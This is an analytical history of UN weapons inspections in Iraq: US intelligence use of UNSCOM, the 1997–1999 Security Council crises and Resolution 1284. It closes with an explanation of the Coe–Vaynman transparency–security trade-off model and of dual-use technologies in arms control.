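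Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum but did not go to Ekéus. He later wondered whether not doing so had been cowardly, and explained that he was "American, above all else". He refused to say whether the activity was the one the Post had described, and acknowledged that he might have misunderstood it entirely. The memorandum would be far better evidence than his memory, since it would show what he suspected and when.

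In January 1999 an unidentified American official admitted that the United States had collected some military information while taking part in the inspections, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. The official could have meant the hidden antennas, but may have meant the interception that UNSCOM had agreed to, which the press was writing about at the time.

The Post's report is probably true. Gellman had documents and several official sources, his earlier reporting on the scanners had held up, and the White House chose not to deny the central claim when a denial would have been useful. But almost everything known about the antennas comes from one newspaper. The CIA told Congress in August 2000 that Iraq had dismantled the camera system. If the dismantled equipment included the relays, Iraqi technicians had a chance to look for the antennas.

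### CIA officers on the teams

American officials disclosed more about the undercover officers than about the antennas. Solomon's 2002 opinion piece *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a New York Times report of 7 January 1999 in which US officials said that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams, gaining first-hand knowledge of the investigation and what the newspaper called "a protected presence inside Baghdad".

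UNSCOM knew that many of its experts came from intelligence services, because it had asked for their skills. The United States was not the only government to send such experts. TIME reported that Russia had contributed a senior KGB officer who had previously served in New York. If the chairman knew who an officer worked for, the officer was not deceiving UNSCOM, whatever Iraq was told, unless he also carried out orders from home while he was there.

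Ritter described one such officer, under the false name "Moe Dobbs". Dobbs was a senior member of the CIA's covert action branch, whose paramilitary specialists know how to work in hostile territory and also, in Ritter's words, "plot coups". The branch supplied some of the staff for the Operational Planning Cell, which the CIA ran to support inspections with its own people and others from the Defense Department. Dobbs helped UNSCOM plan inspections and use American intelligence. Ritter said Ekéus knew where Dobbs worked, though the two of them never talked about it.

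David Kay thought the arrangement was always "a bargain with the devil". He told Frontline that the longer it went on, the more intelligence agencies would feel they had to use their access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons. Ritter made a similar point about Dobbs, who remained a CIA employee even though Ekéus could give him instructions during an inspection. If American policy changed, the agency could give Dobbs other work.

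### The coup attempt of June 1996

In June 1996 a UN team known as UNSCOM 150 was inspecting Special Republican Guard sites in Iraq. At the same time, the United States was backing a plot to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the plotters were counting on units of that force. According to Ritter, the team included nine officers from the CIA's covert action branch, who provided communications, logistics and help with operations.

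Ritter's forthcoming book first brought this to public attention. According to CBS News, The New York Times reported from advance proofs on 23 February 1999 that Ritter thought the nine might have orchestrated the coup attempt, but noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims. When Frontline asked him about it, he was more cautious. He said he had been careful to write that he had "no direct evidence", and that he had wanted to explain why the Iraqis were alarmed.

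Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the coup plot months earlier and knew what was planned. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's most senior ministers, complained to Ekéus about the timing of the inspection. Another Iraqi told Ritter that his team was being used to support a coup. When Ritter objected strongly, the man replied only that the Iraqis knew something.

The case that the team took part in the coup plot rests on coincidence. The Special Republican Guard was at the centre of both the plot and the inspection, and the nine came from the part of the CIA that would organise a coup. But UNSCOM also suspected that force of hiding weapons, so the inspectors would have wanted to visit its sites that summer whether or not anyone was planning a coup. People who were good at working in hostile places were useful for those visits too. Showing that the team took part would require evidence that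 one of the nine did something for the plotters, such as carrying a message or passing on the position of a loyal unit, and Ritter had none.

Ritter published another book on the subject, *Iraq Confidential*, in 2005. Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) introduced it as an account of how the CIA had manipulated and sabotaged the UN's work, and the book's subtitle refers to an "intelligence conspiracy" to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This accusation is firmer than the one he was willing to make in 1999, but it comes from the same witness.

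Ritter's reliability is open to question. Butler praised his skill and courage, but said that Ritter's 1999 book had got an important event wrong. Ritter wrote that Butler had met the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, in Bahrain and then cancelled an inspection, but Butler said no such meeting took place. If Butler is right, Ritter presented as fact something he could not have seen for himself. Ritter's account of UNSCOM 150 is more reliable on who was on the team, because he helped to organise its work.

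### Did inspections guide the bombing?

Operation Desert Fox raised a different question, because even information that governments had obtained properly could have helped their air forces. Ritter's argument depends on the barracks at Tikrit, which American briefers showed in a photograph after the attack. He argued that only someone who had been inside could have known where the commander and the bodyguards slept, and that only his team had been inside.

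That claim is too strong. His team may have been the only foreigners to walk around the barracks, but a defector could have described them, and intercepted radio traffic might have shown who used them. Butler's objection that the Pentagon had many other sources is also inconclusive, since a planner who had them could still have found an inspector's sketch of the sleeping quarters very helpful.

The United States could also get such a sketch without a secret channel, since its intelligence officers in Bahrain helped debrief returning teams. Butler told Frontline that "of course" experts would also brief their governments when they went home, whether they were Russian, French or American.

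The first newspaper reports, in January 1999, made a slightly different claim. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, they drew on people around Annan and said that information about the Iraqi security services, obtained through UNSCOM's work on Iraqi concealment, had helped direct the December attacks. Annan's aides were in a poor position to know how the Pentagon picked its targets. A senior intelligence official told TIME that the material from the 1998 listening devices had "helped us only moderately", but did not explain what it had helped with.

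Some of what inspectors had learned in seven years probably reached the people planning the strikes, but nobody has shown that a particular target was bombed because of an inspection.

The table grades the main allegations, including those about the scanners. "Officially confirmed" covers admissions by American officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Allegation | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
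| UNSCOM inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security forces from 1996 | Officially confirmed | US officials; Ekéus agreed that the UN had run the programme |
| In 1998 the NSA replaced the scanners and received the signals directly | Officially confirmed | US officials, January 1999 |
| The United States kept some intercepts for its own use | Officially confirmed | US officials, who called them a by-product |
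| The United States withheld intercepts that UNSCOM needed | Reported from several sources | Ekéus's memo of 1996 and Ritter; US officials said they passed on everything relevant |
| The interception continued after inspectors left in December 1998 | Reported from several sources | Lynch and The Washington Post; officials told TIME that inspectors had taken the devices out |
| The United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping UNSCOM's own interception | Resting on one witness | Ritter |
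| American intelligence officers worked undercover on inspection teams | Officially confirmed | US officials, quoted by Solomon from The New York Times |
| Technicians hid antennas in the camera relays without UNSCOM's knowledge | Reported from several sources | Officials and documents cited by one newspaper; the US government would not comment |
| Duelfer warned Ritter to stop looking into suspected American collection | Resting on one witness | Ritter |
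| Nine CIA covert action officers served on the team of June 1996 | Resting on one witness | Ritter |
| That team helped the coup attempt | Unproven | Ritter said he had no direct evidence |
| Information from inspections guided the bombing in Desert Fox | Unproven | Ritter's inference and claims by Annan's aides; officials conceded only that some intercepts could have helped |

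## How Iraq used the spying charge and how the Security Council split

Iraq first accused UNSCOM of covering for American spies in August 1991, years before inspectors carried scanners around Baghdad. Iraqi officials repeated the charge in later confrontations, often while demanding relief from sanctions. The Security Council gave it little weight until January 1999, after the inspectors had left Iraq.

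### Complaints about the U-2 and the Americans

Iraq objected to the U-2 before its first flight. According to *Aerial Surveillance Means*, an account by the Iraqi government, officials protested in writing on 6 August 1991 that an American aircraft with an American pilot would raise doubts about UNSCOM's real purpose. A week after the first flight, they asked the UN to confirm that it would hold all the photographs and use them only for disarmament, and they complained that they never got a positive answer. UNSCOM could hardly have given that assurance, because American analysts saw the film first.

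Iraqi officials also suggested substitutes. In August 1993 they discussed Russian and French-built aircraft with UNSCOM and showed its delegation their own photographic laboratories. They later offered an Iraqi plane or one from a neutral state. An Iraqi plane would have defeated the purpose by revealing to Iraq which sites interested the inspectors. A neutral plane was a more serious proposal, and Iraq accepted French Mirage jets, which flew 25 missions for UNSCOM between June and October 1998. According to Iraq, American experts still chose the route.

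The complaints turned into a crisis in the autumn of 1997. In September, UNSCOM inspectors waiting outside a "sensitive" site filmed Iraqis burning documents and tipping ash into a river. On 23 October, the Security Council threatened to stop Iraqi officials from travelling abroad if the obstruction continued. *Iraq-Kuwait* (Browne 2003), a collection of the Council's resolutions, records a vote of ten to none, with China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstaining.

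Six days later Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, announced that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and gave them a week to leave. Iraq's UN ambassador sent Aziz's text to the Council in *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Hamdoon, 1997). Aziz called the U-2 a spy plane operating under UNSCOM's cover. He wanted the Council's permanent members other than the United States to take leading posts in UNSCOM, and invited them to send committees to check the claims of concealment. He also asked the Council to act "very soon" on paragraph 22, the rule that tied the oil embargo to disarmament.

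Aziz attached lists of 12 Americans in important posts in New York, 176 who had worked at the Baghdad monitoring centre since 1994, and 555 who had taken part in inspections or talks since 1991. He claimed that Americans made up almost a third of UNSCOM's staff. Butler put their share at 14%, behind Chile's 22%, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997). According to the news agency IPS, Butler also pointed out that one of the lists included several Britons, a Canadian and a Dane.

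Butler won the argument about numbers with his percentages, but they did not address influence, which Aziz had also complained about. Aziz's New York list named the deputy chairman, the director of operations, Ritter, and members of the missile, biological and chemical teams.

### The expulsion and the Russian deal

United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1997) records that Butler suspended operations the same day, saying that no country could dictate the nationality of his staff. He said that if he accepted the demand, it would be "Today the United States, tomorrow the United Kingdom". Meanwhile, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, Iraq told the IAEA that it would welcome all of the agency's staff as usual, so Iraq objected to UNSCOM rather than to inspections in general.

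The move united the Council against Iraq, at least for a while. On 12 November all 15 members voted to impose the travel ban, including the five that had abstained three weeks earlier. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, insisted that his vote did not mean Russia supported using force.

The next day Iraq ordered the six American inspectors then in the country to leave by road. Butler withdrew everyone else except a skeleton staff. Aziz asked why Butler didn't replace the Americans until the two sides had settled the dispute, and China and Russia reportedly criticised the withdrawal. Butler replied that if he had carried on without the Americans, "I would simply have completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him."

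The crisis ended after Aziz flew to Moscow and agreed with the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, that UNSCOM could return. In exchange, Russia promised to work for a quick end to sanctions and for carrying out paragraph 22 "without additional conditions", according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016). Iraq dropped the demand that had started the crisis, and on 21 November the inspectors went back with their full staff, including the Americans.

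Iraq had also gained three weeks without inspections. Butler said that Iraqis had blocked cameras and moved equipment during that time. The gap may have done less harm than he feared. In December he reported that the equipment was back at the sites his staff had visited, and that they had found no sign of banned work there.

### Ritter's team and the presidential sites

On 12 January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by Ritter, saying it contained too many Americans and Britons. Iraqi officials called Ritter a spy, and the Americans rejected the charge, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). The Council deplored Iraq's decision. But Iraq had some reason for the charge, because Ritter's teams, with UNSCOM's approval, had been recording the radio communications of Saddam Hussein's guards.

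By then the main dispute was over eight presidential sites. Aziz had told Butler in December that inspectors could not enter them "under any circumstances". In January he asked for a three-month pause in attempts to visit presidential and other sensitive sites. The United States and Britain prepared to use force.

Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad on 20 February, the day the Council more than doubled the amount of oil Iraq could sell to pay for food and medicine. He wrote in his memoir that he wanted to give Saddam Hussein a ladder to climb down. On 23 February he and Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding in which Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity. At the eight sites, senior diplomats would accompany the experts under a commissioner whom Annan appointed. The first visits ended successfully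 in early April.

The memorandum dealt with part of Iraq's complaint by letting the diplomats see how inspectors behaved inside presidential compounds. But it did not cover what inspectors could record elsewhere or where they could send their recordings. The United States installed the NSA's receivers that March.

On 2 March the Council unanimously endorsed the memorandum and warned of the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke it. Members immediately disagreed about who would decide on those consequences. Russia, China and France said that only the Council could authorise force. Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, said the resolution's sponsors had assured members that it gave nobody an automatic right to attack.

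### The suspensions of 1998

Relations broke down again in August. Aziz wanted Butler to certify that Iraq had disarmed, and Butler answered that he could not do "disarmament by declaration" without evidence. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM "within its current set-up", the Acronym Institute reported, though monitoring of known sites continued. According to a White House timeline, Iraq's leaders would resume cooperation only if the Council first agreed to lift the oil embargo.

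In September the Council cancelled its next review of sanctions but promised a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance if cooperation resumed. On 31 October Iraq stopped the monitoring as well, which annoyed even the governments that had been arguing its case. The Acronym Institute quoted a French comment that Iraq had "inexplicably" broken off cooperation just as the Council was moving towards France's position. On 5 November the Council unanimously condemned both suspensions.

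President Clinton had already ordered missile attacks when Iraq backed down on 14 November. He called them off, which gave the inspectors one more month.

### Withdrawal, not expulsion

Butler withdrew the inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain began bombing, and Iraq afterwards refused to let them return. Many accounts of the crisis wrongly state that Iraq threw them out.

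Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq had not kept its promise of full cooperation. Iraqi officials had blocked the inspectors at the Ba'ath party headquarters and emptied other sites before they arrived. Butler's staff left by plane and road that night. He told reporters that he had removed them because they could not do their work, and did not mention safety. But Annan confirmed that the American ambassador had advised Butler to withdraw UNSCOM, according to IPS's *POLITICS-IRAQ* (1998).

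Iraq did not expel the weapons inspectors in December 1998. UNSCOM withdrew them, though even Greenstock, Britain's former ambassador to the UN, wrote in *Developments at the UN* that Iraq had expelled them that year. People may be confusing the withdrawal with earlier crises, when Iraq expelled American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped inspections in August 1998. The difference matters because Iraq's argument after the bombing was based on the fact that UNSCOM had left on American advice before the United States bombed Iraq.

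Annan called the findings in Butler's report "a mixed picture", partly because the IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. He offered the Council three choices: drop the promised review, allow Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway. Russia wanted the review and the United States wanted to drop it. The Council was still considering the report when the bombing began, which made the choice moot.

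The United States and Britain did not ask the Council to authorise the attack, relying instead on earlier resolutions, above all the one of 5 November. No other member accepted their reading of that resolution. Greenstock told the Iraq Inquiry that his use of it had "seriously annoyed" his Russian counterpart. France stopped taking part in air patrols over Iraq. The international lawyer Marc Weller, whom the Inquiry also quotes, thought that several governments decided never again to support a finding that someone might use to justify force.

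Iraq said at first that UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and a new structure. In the first week of January it ruled out all inspections.

### What the disclosures changed

Newspaper reports in January 1999 gave Iraq's charge the support it had lacked. According to The Irish Times, Salah al-Mokhtar, a newly appointed Iraqi ambassador, said the reports "prove to the world that Iraq's grievances were justified". He overstated the case, because American officials had confirmed the radio interception but not that the U-2 was on a separate spying mission or that American staff had deliberately prolonged the sanctions.

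Diplomats quickly concluded from the reports that neither the inspection system nor Butler was likely to last much longer, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* in The New York Times (Crossette, 1999). Governments that wanted to defend UNSCOM could no longer dismiss the charge as Iraqi propaganda. Lavrov used the reports to renew his call for Butler's replacement, and Russia later called for eliminating UNSCOM itself.

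The March report on the hidden antennas was more damaging in substance, but by then the Council had ordered a review of the whole inspection system and Butler had announced, on 4 February, that he would not seek another term. The report made it harder to argue for keeping UNSCOM, but the Council had begun looking for an alternative a month earlier.

### What each power wanted

The five permanent members had disagreed about Iraq for years, and each judged the spying affair partly by what it already wanted.

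Russia wanted to lift the embargo and to stop the United States from using force without the Council's consent. In November 1997 Lavrov had told the Council that it could close the nuclear file, that the missile account was almost complete, and that Iraq no longer had the means to make chemical weapons. He turned out to be closer to the truth than UNSCOM, though Iraq had not supplied the proof. Russia also had money at stake. The Arms Control Association noted that China, France and Russia had all lost trade and energy deals to the sanctions. Before the October 1997 vote, Britain's ambassador said that some colleagues seemed to think "oil runs thicker than blood".

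France had similar commercial interests, but President Chirac also objected to the harm sanctions were doing to Iraqi civilians. According to the diary of Tony Blair's press secretary, Chirac argued in March 1998 that sanctions were killing children. French diplomats wanted long-term monitoring instead of the search for old weapons.

China spoke mostly about sovereignty. Its ambassador asked the Council to respect Iraq's territorial integrity and legitimate security concerns, and opposed even the threat of force.

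The United States wanted to keep Saddam Hussein weak and eventually to see him replaced. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said a week after the bombing started that the strategy was to contain him and "to work toward a new government over the long term". Washington therefore had little interest in a finding that Iraq had disarmed, because it would end the oil embargo.

Britain bombed Iraq alongside the United States, but its aims were narrower. In a May 1999 policy review, it settled on containment, with a short-term goal of eliminating Iraq's banned weapons. Eliminating them required inspectors, who could return only under an arrangement that the other powers would tolerate.

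### The Amorim panel and Resolution 1284

Following a Canadian proposal, the Council set up three panels under Amorim on 30 January 1999. One covered disarmament and monitoring, another the humanitarian situation, and the third prisoners of war and missing Kuwaiti property. The disarmament panel had to assess the existing evidence and recommend how to "re-establish an effective disarmament/ongoing monitoring and verification regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Its terms did not include finding out who had spied.

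Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and three from the IAEA. Iraq refused to cooperate at first, then sent papers to counter UNSCOM's. The panel reported on 27 March and proposed a compromise in which a stronger monitoring system would also deal with the unresolved disarmament questions. Its advice on staffing also shaped the new body.

The permanent members then bargained for almost nine months. The United States and Britain wanted tougher rules on access, with sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Russia, France and China wanted the inspectors back but opposed continuing the sanctions. Britain and the Netherlands drafted a text, and American diplomats softened it to meet French and Russian concerns but did not give way on sanctions, according to the Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000). The talks were still unsettled in late November and early December,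 so the Council extended the oil-for-food programme by two weeks, then by one more.

On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, over which member states had more control. It also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, and the Council would suspend sanctions after Iraq had cooperated well for 120 days.

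The Iraq Inquiry found that the abstentions reflected real disagreement about what the resolution meant. None of the three permanent members that abstained used its veto, but their refusal to vote for the resolution weakened it. Iraq rejected it, and no inspector returned until late 2002.

### How much did the spying affair explain?

The disclosures can explain only part of what happened, because much of it came before them. Five members had abstained in October 1997, more than a year before the newspapers reported anything. The Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997) described the Council as already answering Iraqi challenges "with diminishing vigor". Russia and France were also pressing for a switch to monitoring by then, largely because of sanctions. The inspectors had left and Iraq had barred UNSCOM's return before the first detailed report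 appeared on 6 January 1999.

The bombing best explains why UNSCOM collapsed when it did. In early December UNSCOM was still working in Iraq, though badly and against constant obstruction. Two weeks later it had no access, and its two strongest supporters had angered the rest of the Council. Iraq might have backed down again without the bombing, as it had in November 1997, February 1998 and November 1998, although one could argue that UNSCOM was finished anyway because Iraq had halted its work twice in five months.

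The American policy of regime change damaged the inspections more slowly. Aziz argued in 1997 that the United States would keep the embargo whatever Iraq did. Annan later wrote that American talk of never lifting sanctions gave Saddam Hussein an excuse to claim "that the game was fixed". An Iraqi government that expected no reward for cooperating had less reason to reveal its secrets, whether or not it still had weapons to hide.

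The policy of regime change also made the spying more serious, so the two were linked causes. Information about the president's guards is far more threatening in the hands of a government that wants to remove him, and Aziz had made that connection in his letter of October 1997. Iraqi leaders may have sincerely feared spies, but they also used the charge to bargain. They had been complaining since 1991, well before the known eavesdropping began, and in the Moscow deal they let the Americans return in exchange for help on sanctions.

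The disclosures probably mattered most to the choice between repairing UNSCOM and replacing it. But in a comment printed in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekéus said that the British government and its foreign secretary, Robin Cook, had forced UNSCOM's dissolution "in spite of American doubts and hesitations". The two explanations are compatible, since Britain needed Russia and France to acquiesce, and a commission with a new name was one of the few things it could offer them. Without the disclosures, UNSCOM might have survived with a new chairman, but it would still have begun 1999 shut out of Iraq, with three of the five permanent members opposed to the sanctions that gave it leverage.

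## Why access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors for years after destroying most of its banned weapons, even though this prolonged the sanctions and helped bring about the 2003 invasion. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a government can have good reason to obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide. Inspectors who see enough to prove that a state has disarmed may also see enough to help an enemy attack it. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off and uses a mathematical model to show when it rules out any agreement.

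### The model in words

State A fears that state B will arm. The two are also bargaining over something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as invading, launching air strikes, imposing sanctions, supporting a coup or building up its own arms. B decides whether to accept the offer, whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend money on arming, which may fail.

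Without a deal, B arms, because a stronger B can demand a larger share. A then either puts up with this or attacks. Either way, they waste resources they could have divided, so both would gain if B stayed unarmed in return for a larger share. But B may be tempted to arm in secret, and A may be tempted to attack using what its inspectors have learned. Nothing holds A to a promise not to attack.

A country can sometimes check that another is complying with an arms limit without sending inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage that was safe only while other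 countries did not know about it.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that when there is no deal, B keeps inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict, even though A already knows that B is arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of what they would have found.

### The least openness that works and the most that is safe

The table lists the symbols, simplified from the paper's notation. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Iraq or any other country.

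| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a benefit next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| N | Value to B of being newly armed | 5 |
| V | Value to B of having no deal | 3.5 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | Rises with openness |
| a(τ) | Value to A of a conflict with B at that level of openness | Rises with τ, or stays level |
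| b(τ) | Value to B of the same conflict | Falls with τ, or stays level |

When B is closed, A has only its own spies and satellites, which give it a detection chance of τ₀. The two sides' values from conflict are then a(τ₀) and b(τ₀). Inspections raise τ above τ₀. Everything the two sides could share is worth 1 per period, or 1/(1 − δ) = 10 over the whole future.

To find the minimum openness, let D be what B gets by keeping the deal and P what it gets if A catches it cheating. A cheating B pays k. It becomes armed with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ and otherwise the deal continues. B will therefore comply if

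δD ≥ −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)(τP + (1 − τ)D)]

which rearranges to

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](D − P) ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward that B would lose, D − P, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cannot offer a reward larger than the amount the deal saves, S, because beyond that A would be better off without a deal. Putting S in place of D − P and solving for τ gives

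minimum τ = [(δλ(N − P) − k)/(δS) − λ]/(1 − λ)

Suppose that without a deal A would tolerate B's arming, and that A punishes cheating by returning to that situation, so P = V = 3.5. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.17. The deal saves what B would have spent on repeated attempts to arm, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.36. The minimum τ is then about 0.41. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, because B would lose these savings if it were caught.

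The maximum depends on what each side could get by abandoning the deal. B can expel the inspectors and then arm, which is worth −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] = −0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 2.8) = 3.32. A can attack in the next period while B is still open, which is worth δa(τ). The deal has to give both sides at least this much out of a total of 10, and the current period, worth 1, is already settled before either can leave. So

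1 + δa(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

With the illustrative numbers, this becomes 1 + 0.9a(τ) + 3.32 ≤ 10, so a(τ) can be at most about 6.3. The highest τ that keeps a(τ) within that limit is the most openness B can safely allow. If the minimum exceeds this maximum, no deal with inspections exists.

Imagine that A's own intelligence would catch B 10% of the time, and that attacking a closed B is worth 5.5 to A. If inspections that catch B half the time raise this value to 5.8, a deal is possible. Now imagine a country where the weapons sites are full of other secrets, so that inspections with a 41% detection rate already raise it to 6.4. Stricter inspections would make an attack still more attractive, and looser ones would miss too much. (The example keeps B's own value from conflict at 3.5.)

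If inspections revealed nothing that A could use in a conflict, a(τ) would stay at 5.5 and B could give A as much access as it wanted. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is surprising because most explanations of arms races blame the difficulty of seeing what the other side is doing. In the model, that difficulty prevents a deal only when inspections are dangerous to the side being inspected.

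### Iraq and the president's guards

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq using evidence that another political scientist, Gregory Koblentz, assembled partly from captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

The United States needed a high chance of detection. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before, still had the experts, and had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence until the Gulf War. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

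Inspections could have settled the matter. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost compared with the war, despite an insurgency. But before the invasion, an equally thorough search would have had to include the presidential palaces and the Special Security Organization. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam Hussein lived in them. The Special Security Organization had hidden weapons, but it also guarded Saddam at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In the model's terms, each increase in τ also raised a(τ) steeply.

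On the recordings, Saddam Hussein and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Their claim fits the later 1990s better than the start of the inspections, since the crews who drove the calutrons away in June 1991 were plainly hiding weapons equipment.

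Some American intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime, but senior officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A White House paper cited the Special Security Organization's part in the concealment as evidence that Iraq had made no high-level commitment to disarm. But the regime would have kept strangers away from the president's guards whether or not it had weapons.

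Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them however thorough they were, and the war would not have happened. That is too confident, because their basic model assumes that the monitoring state never sees false signs of cheating, and they acknowledge that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. Without records of the weapons Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991, an honest Iraqi declaration could look like another lie, and access to every palace would not have supplied the proof.

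### Other explanations of the obstruction

One popular explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and according to the Iraq Survey Group, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry attacks and that missiles fired at Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, defends this explanation using the FBI's interrogations of Saddam after his capture.

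Saddam Hussein's recordings are better evidence than his interrogations, because he made them while he was still taking the decisions and not for his captors. Koblentz found nothing in the Iraqi records to support the explanation that Saddam was trying to deter Iran, and a good deal that contradicts it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, reports no new evidence for it either. Iraq was also telling the Security Council that it had disarmed, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to frighten Iran.

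A stronger rival explanation is that Iraqi leaders stopped believing cooperation would end the sanctions. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) explains that Saddam Hussein had assumed inspectors would make some visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave. By August 1991 he was complaining to advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received nothing. Later he told them more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

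American officials gave Saddam Hussein grounds for this. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made overthrowing him American policy. Ekéus said afterwards that UNSCOM's approach could work only if the promise to lift sanctions was credible, and that American leaders could not lift them without too much political damage.

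Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma: a threat works only if the target believes that obeying will stop the punishment. In the model, if B expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, D − P is zero, and even certain detection will not deter it from cheating. This problem is separate from the trade-off, because it would remain even if the inspectors learned nothing about the president's guards.

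Iraqi leaders also feared that admitting more would make things worse, and the response to Iraq's disclosures after Hussein Kamel defected supported that fear. The CIA later concluded that these disclosures were a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time they convinced Western governments that Iraq was a master of deception. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes leaders who could expect neither confession nor denial to get the sanctions lifted, and who had trouble controlling their subordinates. Officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of her seminar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Some of them feared his anger if they disclosed anything new, even with permission.

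These explanations overlap, and the best account probably combines several of them. Iraq's desire to protect the regime explains why it resisted most at the palaces and security offices. Its loss of hope that sanctions would be lifted better explains why it stopped cooperating altogether when it did, in August 1998. Pauly accepts that the inspectors' demands threatened the regime, though he thinks this mattered more after 1998 than before.

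Pauly admits that his theory does not explain why Iraq let inspectors back in late 2002, when it had even less reason to expect a reward. The trade-off model explains this decision better. In that model, a frightened government will accept inspections that it would otherwise consider too dangerous. The threat of invasion made having no deal much worse for Iraq, which lowers V, and a lower V raises the limit on a(τ). If V falls from 3.5 to 3 in the illustrative example, the limit rises from about 6.3 to 6.7.

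### When the technology itself is the problem

In Iraq the trade-off was severe largely because the same people handled both weapons and bodyguards. Elsewhere the technology itself can make it severe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies, nearly all of which also have civilian uses, in two respects.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship is easy to identify by its heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, which raises the minimum τ.

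Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology is enormously important but has only a few uses, usually at isolated sites, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Drones have many uses, so an inspector in a drone factory might learn about many kinds of weapons and commercial products. High integration makes a(τ) rise faster.

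| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on states' own intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

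Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The one arms control agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Satellites moved into the zone as they developed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators were then trying to ban anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information. The talks failed, as did another attempt later in the decade.

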